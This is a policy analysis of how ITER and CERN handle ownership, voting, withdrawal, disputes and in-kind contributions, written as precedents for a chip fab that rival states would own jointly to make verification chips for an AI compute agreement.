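# ITER and CERN as precedents for a technical facility jointly owned by rival states

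## ITER, CERN and the idea of a jointly owned chip plant

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are building together in southern France. Twenty-five states, nearly all of them European, own and run CERN, a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Each organization was set up by treaty and has a Council of government representatives that makes the major decisions.

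ITER and CERN are relevant to a proposal, made for agreements on artificial intelligence, that rival states should jointly own and operate a factory for the chips they would use to check on one another. They are two of the largest of the few technical facilities that have had rival states among their participants.

### ITER

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases a great deal of energy. Fusion on Earth requires heating deuterium, a form of hydrogen used as fuel, to more than 100 million degrees Celsius, compared with about 15 million in the Sun, according to Evroux's *Nuclear fusion*, a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament. No solid wall can hold matter that hot, so ITER will use magnets to keep the fuel inside a ring-shaped vacuum chamber, a design called a tokamak. ITER's target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50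 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

ITER's chamber will measure about 19 metres across and 11 metres high, according to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). Slides for the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), a training course in Trieste, put the weight of the whole device at roughly 23,000 tonnes. Evroux gives an estimated construction cost of €18–22 billion.

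The ITER Organization is building the machine and will later operate it. Its seven Members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The EU countries take part through Euratom as a single Member, so the seven represent more than thirty countries. Europe, as host, covers 45.5% of the construction cost and the other six Members cover 9.1% each, mostly by supplying finished parts instead of money.

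The ITER Organization had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Report on Human Resources 2025* (2026). Of these, 684 were European, 103 Russian, 100 Chinese, 73 South Korean, 58 Japanese, 42 American and 19 Indian. Russian and Chinese staff each outnumber Americans by more than two to one at a nuclear site in a NATO country. Thousands of other people work on the project, at the site and in the Members' countries.

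ITER came out of the Cold War. At the Geneva summit of November 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to President Ronald Reagan that their countries develop fusion energy in an international project, according to the ITER Organization's *History*. The joint statement from the summit had 13 points. In the last, according to the ITER Organization, the two leaders "advocated the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion. The statement also included the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war and a plan for more sport on television, according to the ITER Organization's *40 years ago in Geneva*.

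Fusion scientists on both sides of the Cold War had worked together well before Reagan and Gorbachev backed a joint project at their 1985 summit, and some influential ones had been asking for this kind of political support for years. Because the field was already used to cooperating, ITER is a somewhat easier test of whether rivals can work together than the story of the summit suggests.

Progress afterwards was slow. In 1986 the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Euratom agreed to design a large fusion machine together. Conceptual design began in 1988, and the participants approved a final design in 2001. China and South Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005, when the Members chose the French site. Ministers signed the treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), in Paris on 21 November 2006. It came into force on 24 October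 2007, nearly 22 years after the summit. That would probably be too long for states that wanted a chip plant for an AI agreement.

Crews are assembling ITER's core from nine modules, each a 40-degree slice of the ring with its magnets attached. South Korean firms and institutes supplied four of the nine chamber sections, and European ones supplied the other five. On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews lowered the seventh module into place between two others, with about five centimetres to spare on either side. 罗 (2026) gives this account in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and lists the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the last two modules. Welders will then close the ring.

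According to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*, ITER is scheduled to start research operation in 2034 and reach full magnetic energy in 2036. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the hydrogen mixture meant to produce the 500 megawatts, is scheduled to follow in 2039.

The current concern at ITER is money. Representatives of all seven Members, including Russia, China and the United States, met on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council* (2026). The official account, ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), praises the progress of the work. Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from a union of European Commission staff, reports that the Council agreed at the same meeting that the organisation should plan for a shortfall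 of about €170 million a year, a fifth of its income, and that management expected to cut 6–8% of staff positions. The union is campaigning against the dismissals and its account is partisan, but it attributes these figures to a message that the Director-General sent to all staff. The two accounts are compatible, because construction can run ahead of schedule while the Members' funding falls short.

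### CERN

CERN's physicists study what matter is made of by colliding particles at nearly the speed of light and recording what comes out. Their main instrument is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border. Two of its experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012.

CERN is half a century older than the ITER Organization. Twelve European states signed its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) eight years after the end of a war in which several of them had fought each other. They were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The convention entered into force on 29 September 1954. It limited CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", barred it from work for military requirements,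 and obliged it to publish its results or make them generally available. Those terms made sharing a nuclear laboratory much less dangerous, since a partner had little to gain by stealing results that CERN would release anyway.

Eleven of CERN's twelve founders are still full members, which CERN calls Member States; Yugoslavia left in 1961. The other 14 Member States are Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Each Member State has one vote in the Council, which in practice aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

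CERN also has several kinds of looser ties outside this core, which its *Our Member States* describes. Eleven countries are Associate Member States, seven of them in or near Europe (Croatia, Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Türkiye and Ukraine) and four farther away (Brazil, Chile, India and Pakistan). Japan and the United States are observers for matters concerning the LHC, and the European Union and UNESCO are also observers. More than 40 countries, including both Iran and the United States, have International Cooperation Agreements, which are renewable and normally last five years.

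Countries without a vote at CERN can still take a large part in its work. CERN pays for the accelerators but covers only part of the cost of the experiments, the huge detectors that record the collisions. Funding agencies from Member States and other countries finance, build and operate the detectors together, so a physicist from a country with no vote may well have spent a career on a detector that country helped to pay for. More than 600 institutes and universities use CERN's facilities.

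CERN is now rebuilding the LHC, and its new Director-General, Mark Thomson, described the work in a talk at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW). To succeed the LHC, CERN wants to build a much larger ring, the Future Circular Collider, for about €16 billion. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) predicts hard negotiations over the money. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, judged that the science was settled but the funding was not. The physicist Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, also thought the scientific case was clear, but considered construction far from guaranteed.

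### Why rivals might want to share a chip plant

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a film, print a pattern on it with light and etch part of the film away, then repeat these steps for each layer until the wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. One advanced chip can contain tens of billions of transistors. The pattern starts as the designers' computer file and reaches the wafer through a mask, which works like a stencil. Anyone who can change the file, the mask or the manufacturing process can change the chip.

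A verification chip would let a country show other states that it is keeping an agreement on AI. Suppose two governments agreed to limit the computing power that either may use to train a single AI model. They wouldn't trust each other's word, but they wouldn't want each other's inspectors in their data centres either. A chip inside or beside the AI hardware could instead record how much computing was done there and sign the record with a secret cryptographic key. The other government could then check that the record came from that chip and had not been altered, although the agreement would still depend on the chip being reliable.

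If one of the two governments controls the fab, its rival has to install the chips in its own most sensitive data centres, where a hidden circuit might leak secrets or switch the machines off on command. The rival also has to trust the records from the maker's data centres, but the maker could produce a special batch of chips for use at home that undercounts, or keep copies of the keys and forge the records. If the rival makes the chips instead, the other government has the same worries. Each government can therefore have good reason to refuse the other's chips, even if both sincerely want the agreement.

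Testing finished chips provides only limited assurance. Engineers can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it under an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip and verifies only that one. The next chip from the same production line may differ by a few transistors among billions. Buying from a third country is also possible, but it shifts suspicion to whoever can pressure that country's government.

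The idea is for both rivals to own and run a chip plant together. Engineers from each side would be present at every stage, from the design file to the finished wafer, so that each side would be in a position to notice if the other tampered with the chips. The scheme can work without goodwill, but only if each side can see everything that matters, neither can lock the other out, and the plant stays open when relations turn bad.

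ITER and CERN have a record on ownership, staffing, location and the rules for leaving, which largely determine whether rival states can own a complicated technical plant together for decades and keep it working. They offer much less evidence on whether joint staffing would catch a saboteur, because neither makes a product that one participant could use to deceive another.

### Rivals as Members and rivals as guests

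ITER and CERN set different precedents for a jointly owned chip plant, though people often cite them together as examples of science across political divides. In ITER, the rivals are full Members. The Soviet Union was in the project from the first design agreement. Russia has a seat on the Council today and still takes part despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported.

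Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia was ever a Member State of CERN. Soviet and later Russian physicists worked there as outside partners, under agreements with CERN. Some came through the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, an international organisation in Russia that had its own agreement with CERN. Yugoslavia was the only communist state to belong to CERN during the Cold War. Poland joined in 1991, and Czechoslovakia and Hungary in 1992. CERN's Council suspended JINR's observer status in March 2022, and CERN does not currently list Russia in any category of participant.

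| | At ITER | At CERN |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Observer for the LHC, with a cooperation agreement |
| China | Member | Cooperation agreement |
| Russia | Member | Formerly an outside partner, now in no category |
| India | Member | Associate Member State |

The United States and China, the most likely pair for a shared fab, are thus both outsiders at CERN. An outside partner can contribute people, equipment and money, but it does not own the laboratory, and its agreement can lapse. Physicists can accept this because CERN publishes its results anyway. A state in the same position at a fab would again rely on chips from a plant its rival controls, which is the problem joint ownership was meant to solve. CERN is still useful evidence of how a shared laboratory can last seventy years and how it treats outside partners. ITER is the only precedent for rivals as co-owners, and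 its machine has yet to run.

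## Ownership, voting, withdrawal and expulsion

The ITER Organization holds the project's property in its own name, so China, which is paying 9.1% of the construction cost, does not own 9.1% of the machine. The seven Members have seats and votes in the organization's Council and a duty to contribute. CERN works in much the same way. Rival states could use this model to own a chip plant together without deciding which machines or rooms belonged to which country.

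### What the members own

A treaty can make an international organisation a legal person, able to sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Article 5 of ITER's treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, gives the ITER Organization that status in the territory of every Member. CERN also has that status. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* also lists CERN's immunity from national courts and its inviolable premises, which local authorities may not enter without permission.

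Six Members agreed to grant the ITER Organization's immunities under a common agreement, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), but the United States chose to grant them under its own International Organizations Immunities Act. Congress could therefore change the details without the other Members' consent, although the ITER treaty would still oblige the United States to grant whatever immunities the organisation needs for its work.

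When a Member delivers a component, the treaty counts it as one of the organisation's resources, which may be used only for the project. Russia made one of the machine's six poloidal field coils, the large ring-shaped magnets that help control the fuel, according to ITER's Director-General (Barabaschi, 2025, *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*). The treaty would not entitle Russia to take the magnet back if it left ITER.

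ITER has no shares for a Member to sell. In an ordinary company, a government could sell its shares to an ally, or the host country could freeze them under sanctions. A state that wants to join ITER has to apply to the ITER Council. CERN makes states that join later pay towards what the others have already built. The CERN Council sets the amount, and the money reduces the other states' contributions.

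Members have the right to examine how the ITER Organization is run. Each has a seat on the board that audits the accounts. Every two years the Council also appoints an independent assessor, who has access to the staff, books and records the job requires. The owners of a chip plant would want similar access to design files and production lines.

Under Article 15, membership does not make a state liable for the ITER Organization's acts, omissions or debts. If an accident at the site injured people nearby and the compensation exceeded what the organisation's budget and insurance could cover, the Members would have to consult one another about raising the budget, but an increase would need the votes of all seven. The treaty gives the victims no claim against the governments.

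Unlike ITER's agreement, CERN's convention makes Member States pay any debts left if the organization closes, in proportion to their contributions for that year. Lenders to CERN therefore have a firmer promise of repayment than lenders to the ITER Organization. Governments setting up a chip plant would probably prefer ITER's rule, because a fault in the chips could shut down data centres worth far more than the plant.

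### How the two Councils vote

At CERN, each Member State has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting. Important ones need two-thirds of all the Member States, which is 17 of the current 25. Only a few need unanimity, which ITER's treaty requires far more often.

| Decision | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing or removing the Director-General | Unanimity | Two-thirds of all Member States |
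| Admitting a new member | Unanimity | Unanimity |
| Budget | Unanimity for the total; weighted vote for each year | Two-thirds of the states voting |
| Changing how members share costs | Unanimity | Two-thirds of all Member States |
| Amending the treaty | Unanimity, then ratification by every Member | Acceptance by every Member State |
| Expelling a member | No rule | Two-thirds of all Member States |

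ITER's Council also needs unanimity to adopt staff and financial regulations, set the main management structure and the number of staff, borrow money, cooperate with outsiders or waive immunity. The Members must first try to reach consensus on other matters, including the annual budget, senior appointments below the Director-General, rules for managing intellectual property, and the purchase or sale of land. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted to reflect their contributions.

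The treaty leaves the voting weights to the Council's rules. The European Commission's figures come from the draft negotiators had prepared by 2006. The Members may have changed the weights since, though only by a unanimous vote.

| Votes | During construction | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 3 | 6 |
| United States | 1 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 3 |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia | 1 each | 2 each |
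| Total | 9 | 20 |
| Needed for a decision | 6 | 11, from at least four Members |

Euratom pays nearly half of ITER's construction cost but has only a third of the votes. During construction, it needs the support of three other Members to pass anything, and the other six can outvote it only if they all vote together. If the United States and China voted against an annual budget and every other Member voted for it, the budget would pass by seven votes to two.

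Once the machine is operating, Euratom could lose a vote even with one other Member's support. Euratom, Japan and the United States would have the most votes, 12 of the 20 in total, but they would still need the support of a fourth Member (China, India, South Korea or Russia) to run ITER.

Still, a Member has much more power over decisions that need unanimity, including whether to extend the Director-General's term or end it early. The Director-General appoints the staff and directs their work for a five-year term, which the Council may extend once. Any Member can block the extension, but no Member can get a Director-General dismissed early unless the other six agree. CERN's Council can dismiss its Director-General with 17 votes. A state that suspected the head of a joint chip plant of helping its rival would find ITER's rule frustrating, because the rival could block a dismissal. Under CERN's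 rule, it would have to worry that the rival might assemble a majority and install someone friendly.

The unanimity rule for lifting immunity could also cause trouble at a chip plant, because if an engineer were accused of sabotage, the engineer's own government could stop the Council from lifting the immunity. The immunity might not apply in such a case, though, since ITER's staff have only the immunities they need for their work.

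Unanimous approval by the ITER Council doesn't guarantee funding. Barabaschi reported in October 2025 that the Council had approved ITER's new schedule overall, but had approved the costs only to the end of 2028, subject to agreement from the Members' capitals. The machine is due to start research operation in 2034.

A CERN Member State loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed the total it owed for the current and previous years. A two-thirds majority of all Member States can let it keep voting if they accept that the reasons for not paying were beyond its control. ITER's treaty sets no penalty for arrears. A chip plant would probably need both the penalty and the exception, because sanctions can block payments from a state willing to make them.

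A plant with only two owners could not use majority voting, since every disagreement would be a tie. The owners would have to agree on everything or bring in other states. Weighted voting works at ITER because ITER has five Members besides the United States and China, and neither country can count on the support of all five. If the two countries owned a plant with a few smaller partners, each would closely examine how those partners were likely to vote.

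### Leaving and expulsion

Before ITER had a treaty, participants could leave fairly easily. The United States left the design work in 1998 and came back in 2003, and Canada withdrew from the negotiations that December. The treaty made leaving harder. Under Article 26, no Member could give notice of withdrawal until the treaty had been in force for ten years, and Euratom, as the Host Party, can never withdraw.

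The ten years ended in October 2017. Any of the other six Members could have given notice since then, but the ITER Organization reported that all seven were still taking part when the Council met in June 2026. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a Member gives notice, so a Member that gave notice in 2027 would leave at the end of 2028.

A Member that leaves ITER still owes its full share of the construction cost. If it leaves while ITER is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and dealing with its radioactive parts. The cheapest time to leave is therefore shortly before operation begins, when a Member could avoid the running costs and, on the wording of Article 26, the decommissioning costs too. It would then have paid for the machine without taking part in the research, though it would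 keep the rights it had already acquired, including licences to use technology.

These rules probably discourage a Member from leaving to save money. They would do less to stop one leaving for political reasons, since the treaty provides no way to collect the money from a government that refuses to pay.

CERN's convention barred withdrawal for its first seven years, which ended in 1961. A Member State can now leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. However, when CERN starts a new programme, such as the construction of an accelerator, the Council can set a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period. A state that has joined the programme must stay for the minimum period. ITER's Members have no such spending limit for construction, though raising the total budget requires their unanimous consent.

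CERN's Member States can also expel a member that fails to fulfil its obligations. Article XIII of CERN's convention requires a vote of two-thirds of all Member States, but no prior court ruling. The clause never applied to Russia, which was not a Member State.

ITER's treaty has no expulsion clause, so six Members cannot vote out the seventh, even if it stops paying, breaks the rules or invades a neighbour. They also cannot remove it by ending the treaty, because all the parties, including that Member, must agree to end it.

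There is a case for each rule at a chip plant. A strong reason to copy ITER is that a state will hesitate to put its money and engineers into a plant if a hostile majority could expel it during a crisis and keep the plant. But under ITER's rules, if inspectors caught one owner altering the masks, that owner would keep its seat, vote and veto, and the others' only remedy would be to leave a plant they had paid for.

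A possible compromise is to suspend a violating state's access to sensitive work but let it remain a member. ITER's treaty does not provide for this. The closest precedent is a CERN rule that suspends a state's vote but not its membership, and it applies only to unpaid contributions.

### Britain's exit through Euratom

Britain had taken part in ITER only through Euratom, so it left ITER by leaving Euratom, without giving ITER notice. It left Euratom and the European Union on 31 January 2020, although EU and Euratom rules continued to apply to it until the end of that year.

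Under Article 21, the ITER Agreement applies to the territories Euratom covers, so when Britain left Euratom, it also left ITER. The Council did not vote on this, and the withdrawal rules in Article 26 did not apply, because the Member was Euratom, which was staying. Euratom still owed the other Members the whole European share.

The British government could have rejoined ITER by joining Euratom's research programme from outside the EU. In September 2023 it decided to spend the money on fusion research at home instead. Leaving the EU did not affect Britain's place at CERN, because Britain is a Member State there in its own right.

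States can join ITER through Euratom as well as leave through it. A new applicant needs the Council's unanimous consent, but Croatia came under the treaty when it joined the EU in 2013, and the United States, China and Russia had no vote on its entry. Switzerland, which has never belonged to the EU, was covered from the start because it was associated with Euratom's fusion programme.

This did little harm at ITER, because adding another European country hardly threatened the other members. At a chip plant, however, a country could gain access by joining a group of states that held a single membership, even if another owner would have refused to admit it. A country that left the group might take with it engineers who knew how the plant protected its chips. The other owners would need a say in which countries could take part through a joint member, and rules for what happened when one of those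 countries left.

### Settling disputes

When ITER's Members disagree about the treaty, they must first consult one another. If that fails, any party to the dispute can ask the Chair of the Council to mediate. The Chair must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish within another 60, and then write a report recommending a solution. The parties can reject the recommendation, and the dispute goes to arbitration only if they agree to it.

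If the Chair comes from one of the Members in the dispute, a Council representative from an uninvolved Member mediates instead. This precaution does not guarantee a mediator whom both sides trust. For example, Eisuke Tada of Japan chaired the June 2026 Council meeting. In a dispute between the United States and China, Beijing might not regard a representative of Japan, an American ally, as neutral.

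CERN's Member States have accepted a stricter procedure. If the Council cannot settle a dispute between them about the convention, they must submit it under Article XI to the International Court of Justice, whose judgments are binding, unless they agree on another method. But Article XI covers only disputes between states, while ITER's procedure also covers disputes between a Member and the ITER Organization.

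A binding judgment would be less useful between great powers. The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto its decisions. Cases also tend to take years, and a government that suspected a hidden circuit in its chips would want an answer in weeks. ITER's 90 days are closer to what a chip plant would need, but a mediator can only recommend a compromise. Whether someone has altered a chip is a factual question that engineers would have to answer.

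### ITER's expiry date

CERN's convention has no end date. ITER's treaty runs for 35 years from 24 October 2007, so it will expire in October 2042. The treaty reserves the last five years, or a shorter period if France agrees, for deactivation, which means putting the machine into a safe condition before decommissioning.

That timetable is out of date. Deuterium–tritium operation, the purpose for which the Members are building ITER, is due to begin in 2039, two years after deactivation was supposed to start.

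| Date | What the treaty requires | What the current schedule plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | By October, the Council sets up a committee on extending the treaty | Research operation begins |
| 2036 | By October, the Council decides on an extension | The magnets reach full energy |
| 2037 | In October, deactivation begins | |
| 2039 | | Deuterium–tritium operation begins |
| 2042 | In October, the treaty expires | |
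| 2052 | In October, the treaty expires if the Council has extended it for the maximum time | |

The problem predates the latest delay. Under the previous schedule, deuterium–tritium operation was to begin in 2035, according to slides by Becoulet of the ITER Organization. That would have left only about two years for it before deactivation. Recent progress does little to close the gap, which is measured in years. Assembly is about six months ahead of the current schedule, by an estimate quoted in Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

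The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years in total. If it used all ten and kept the last five for deactivation, ITER could run on deuterium and tritium from 2039 to 2047. Without an extension, France could agree to shorten deactivation, but the treaty would still expire about three years after the first deuterium-tritium experiments, so in practice ITER needs the extension. The ITER Organization's statement on the June 2026 Council meeting does not mention an extension, though the Council has until 2034 to set up the committee.

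An extension requires unanimity, so in 2036 any Member will be able to block it. By then each should have paid for nearly all of its share of the machine, and blocking the extension would mean losing much of what it had paid for. A Member therefore seems more likely to use the veto to bargain than to close ITER. The treaty limits the bargaining, because the Council may not approve an extension that changes the framework of the Members' contributions or the nature of the organisation's work. Such changes, or a term beyond 2052, would require an amendment that every Member ratified.

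An expiry date might make governments more willing to sign a treaty for a chip plant. But if renewal needs unanimity, any owner could close the plant by refusing to renew, and the date may fall during a crisis. It would be safer for the treaty to last at least as long as the AI agreement that depends on the plant. A treaty with no end date and a right to leave, like CERN's, would be a simpler way to achieve that.

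The owners would also have to agree in advance on what happens to the plant when the treaty ends. ITER's facilities will go to France, along with a decommissioning fund that the organisation is to build up while the machine operates. France must then report regularly to the Members that paid into the fund. This is reasonable because a radioactive machine at the end of its life will be more of a liability than an asset.

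If the host inherited a working fab, it would gain from letting the treaty lapse, and it would acquire the equipment and records used to make chips still running in its rival's data centres. CERN's rule handles money more fairly. Switzerland, as the state where CERN has its seat, would be responsible for winding it up, and any surplus would go to the remaining Member States in proportion to what each had paid in since joining. But the owners of a chip plant could not divide its masks and cryptographic keys that way, and would have to destroy them together, with each side watching.

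## Contributing components instead of money

The Members of ITER contribute about 90% of the machine in kind rather than in money, according to slides for the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School. India, for example, supplied the cryostat, a steel vacuum chamber 29 metres high that surrounds the magnets and helps keep them cold, and received credit towards its share of the cost. Members can also contribute in kind by providing services or lending staff.

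CERN's Member States contribute money, and CERN buys the components. The owners of a chip plant would have to choose between this system and contributing components themselves. The choice would affect trust as well as cost, because whoever supplies a machine has the first chance to tamper with it.

### From cost share to credit

Euratom bears five-elevenths (45.5%) of ITER's construction cost, and each of the other six Members bears one-eleventh (9.1%). Once the machine is running, Euratom will pay 34%, the United States and Japan 13% each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia 10% each, according to Evroux.

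The Members divided up the construction work by agreeing on a value for each part of the machine and on who would supply it. They express these values in ITER Units of Account (IUA). One IUA was worth $1,000 in January 1989, and the Director-General updates its value in euros every year using an index of European consumer prices. In 2024 it was worth €2,082, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). Consumer prices in Europe don't closely follow the price of special steel or the wages of South Korean welders, so a part's agreed value can drift away from its real cost even if manufacturing goes as planned.

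Each Member delivers its parts through a Domestic Agency, which has its own staff and budget and signs its own contracts with industry. Most of the money for Europe's agency comes from Euratom, according to Fusion for Energy's *F4E 2025 Final Accounts* (2026), the agency's own accounts. The Director-General of ITER does not manage these agencies. A component goes through the following steps:

1. The ITER Organization and the Domestic Agency sign a procurement arrangement, which specifies the component.
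2. The agency hires companies or laboratories to make it, and pays them.
3. When the work reaches an agreed milestone, the agency asks for credit.
4. The ITER Organization checks the work and, if satisfied, releases part of the credit in IUA.

A Member therefore earns credit gradually. According to the ITER Organization's annual report for 2024, India had received 94% of its credit for the cryostat by the end of that year, but Russia had received only 0.6% of its credit for the panels it is making for the first wall, the surface that faces the hot fuel. By then China, India, Russia and the United States had signed all their procurement arrangements, and Japan and South Korea had signed nearly all of theirs by value.

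The ITER Organization also needs money to pay its staff, assemble the machine and buy what no Member supplies. In 2024 it asked the Members for €386 million in cash or services it counts as cash, and credited them with €216 million for components. Among the six Members with equal shares, the requests ranged from €24 million for Japan to €62 million for the United States. Such requests differ partly because a Member whose components are worth less than its share makes up the rest in cash.

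By the end of 2024, ITER had asked its Members for a total of €5.3 billion in cash and had credited them with 1.81 million IUA for components, or about €3.8 billion at that year's rate. On paper, the Members had given more money than parts, although the parts make up nearly the whole machine. This is partly because many parts were still unfinished and the cash also covered many years of salaries, and partly because the credits leave out much of what the parts cost to make.

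### When a part costs twice its credit

Suppose a Member agrees to supply a component worth 48,000 IUA, which is about €100 million at the 2024 rate, but production problems raise the cost to €200 million. The Member still receives only 48,000 IUA in credit. The other six Members pay nothing more, so the Member's own taxpayers bear the extra €100 million unless the manufacturer agreed to a fixed price.

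| | Cost to the Member | Credit received | Value in ITER's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component costs what the Members expected | €100 million | 48,000 IUA | €100 million |
| The cost doubles | €200 million | 48,000 IUA | €100 million |
| The factory finds a cheaper method | €60 million | 48,000 IUA | €100 million |

Fixing the credit for each component in advance gives each Member a reason to keep its own costs down, and nobody has to audit anybody else's factories. If ITER gave credit for actual spending, a Member with low wages would have to build more of the machine than a Member with high wages to cover the same share. An inefficient factory would also earn its government more credit than an efficient one.

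A Member also can't avoid an overrun by handing the work back. If the ITER Organization takes over a job from a Member, the Member pays the difference between the job's estimated cost and the credit for it. These payments came to €9 million in 2024.

Design changes are an exception. From 2015 the Members paid into a common fund for changes to the project's design and scope, which the Council replaced with two reserves in 2024. One of them reimburses Domestic Agencies for changes that the ITER Organization has ordered or agreed to. If such a change had caused €30 million of the overrun in the example, the agency could claim that amount, leaving its government to cover the remaining €70 million. This gives an agency with rising costs an incentive to attribute them to design changes.

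A Member's spending can far exceed its credit. The United States contributed more than $2.9 billion to ITER from 2007 to 2023, adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. At the end of 2023, the ITER Organization valued everything it had received from the United States, in cash and in kind, at €697 million. Overruns explain only part of this gap, because the American figure also includes research, design and hardware that had not yet earned credit.

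This is why nobody can say exactly what ITER costs. The Congressional Research Service puts the American contribution at about 9% of the international total, but that is the share the Members agreed on, measured in IUA, and the American share of actual spending can't be inferred from it. Treating the 9% as a share of spending would put the total at about $32 billion, far above Evroux's estimate of €18–22 billion for construction.

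Calculating the true cost would mean adding up what seven governments had spent in different currencies over two decades and deciding which salaries and overheads to count. The ITER Organization's accountants instead use the agreed values "in the absence of a better means to assess the fair value" of the components.

The owners of a chip plant could probably accept not knowing its exact cost. The bigger problem with copying ITER's system is that it doesn't require Members to inspect one another's factories. If a state contributed a machine for printing circuits, its rival would care less about the price than about who had worked on the machine and what software it contained. Article 13 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* is a useful precedent because it obliges each Member to host a field team from the ITER Organization where its work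 requires one. A similar clause could let a chip plant station joint teams of inspectors with its equipment makers.

### Why the Members wanted to build parts themselves

Governments find it easier to justify spending on an international project if the money goes to companies at home. The American agency has awarded more than 1,000 contracts since 2007, to companies, universities and national laboratories in 46 states and the District of Columbia, according to the ITER Organization. Congress has to approve the funding every year, and it helps that so many of its members have a supplier in their state. Japan's agency has also awarded more than 1,000 contracts, Russia's 800 and South Korea's more than 300.

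The Members also wanted to learn how to build a fusion reactor. If a country had sent only money, its companies would not have learned how to make the magnets. Several Members therefore wanted to help build the most difficult systems, and the negotiators often divided one system among several makers.

| System | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Superconducting cable for the toroidal field magnets, which surround the vacuum vessel | Japan 25%, South Korea 20.2%, Russia 19.3%, United States 7.8%, China 7.5%, Europe the rest |
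| Nine sectors of the vacuum vessel | Europe five, South Korea four |
| Openings in the vessel | Russia the upper ones, South Korea the middle and lower ones |
| Shielding inside the vessel's walls | India |
| 24 gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with microwaves | Japan eight, Russia eight, Europe six, India two |
| Shield blocks behind the first wall | China 50.2%, South Korea 49.8% |
| Central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the ring | Japan the cable, United States the magnet modules |

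Six of ITER's seven Members made the same superconducting cable. A single buyer seeking the lowest price would hardly have set up production in so many places. But the arrangement worked, and by the end of 2024 the five Members other than Europe had delivered every length they owed.

The vacuum vessel was harder to divide than the magnet cable. Cable from several factories can go into different magnets, but the vessel's nine steel sectors, made on two continents, have to fit together in one ring, with Indian shielding inside the walls and Russian and South Korean ports attached. A mistake by one maker can therefore delay all the others.

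Members can change who makes what. Euratom transferred some of its work to Japan, and more than half the credit recorded for Japan by the end of 2024 was a European contribution to that work. South Korea made four sectors, two under its procurement arrangement and two under a direct contract with the ITER Organization.

Russia is responsible for testing the surfaces of the divertor, the part at the bottom of the chamber that removes heat and waste, including surfaces made by other Members. In 2024 its engineers finished testing a European sample and prepared to test a Japanese one, so Europe and Japan were relying on a Russian laboratory during the war in Ukraine. A chip plant would need much more of this kind of testing, and the results would be harder to trust. Russia gains little by passing a bad divertor part, since the failure would damage a machine it partly paid for, but a state that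 had hidden a circuit in a chip would gain from falsely passing it.

Splitting the supply of a chip plant's equipment among its owners, as ITER's Members did with their machine, would be a mistake if the aim was trust. Each owner would have to inspect every machine its rival contributed. If both had supplied parts of the same machine, each could also blame the other when that machine failed.

### The defects of 2022

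In May 2022 a team of 50 lowered ITER's first sector module into the pit where the machine will stand. The module and its lifting gear together weighed 1,380 tonnes. In November the ITER Organization announced that it was stopping assembly of the vacuum vessel because the vessel sectors and the thermal shield both needed repairs. Its *Annual Report 2022* explains what had gone wrong.

All three sectors delivered by then were the wrong shape. The makers weld each sector together from four smaller segments, and the heat and stress of welding had distorted them. The sectors' edges no longer matched the design closely enough for automated machines to weld one sector to the next.

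The thermal shield is a set of cooled panels that protects the very cold magnets from heat. Some of its cooling pipes had cracked because chlorine left near the welds had slowly corroded the metal. Bending the pipes and welding them to the panels had made the problem worse. Since other panels might crack later, the engineers decided to replace all the pipes.

South Korea had supplied all three sectors and was also responsible for the thermal shield. Crews had to remove the installed module from the pit and dismantle it before repairing it. They resumed assembling modules in September 2024, after a nearly two-year interruption.

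In-kind supply seems to have made these faults harder to deal with early. The makers worked for a Domestic Agency, the assembly crews worked for the ITER Organization, and the first module was already in the pit when the project stopped to repair it. In-kind supply probably did not cause the faults, though. Nobody had built a vacuum vessel like this before, and a company working directly for the ITER Organization could also have distorted the steel or left chlorine on a pipe.

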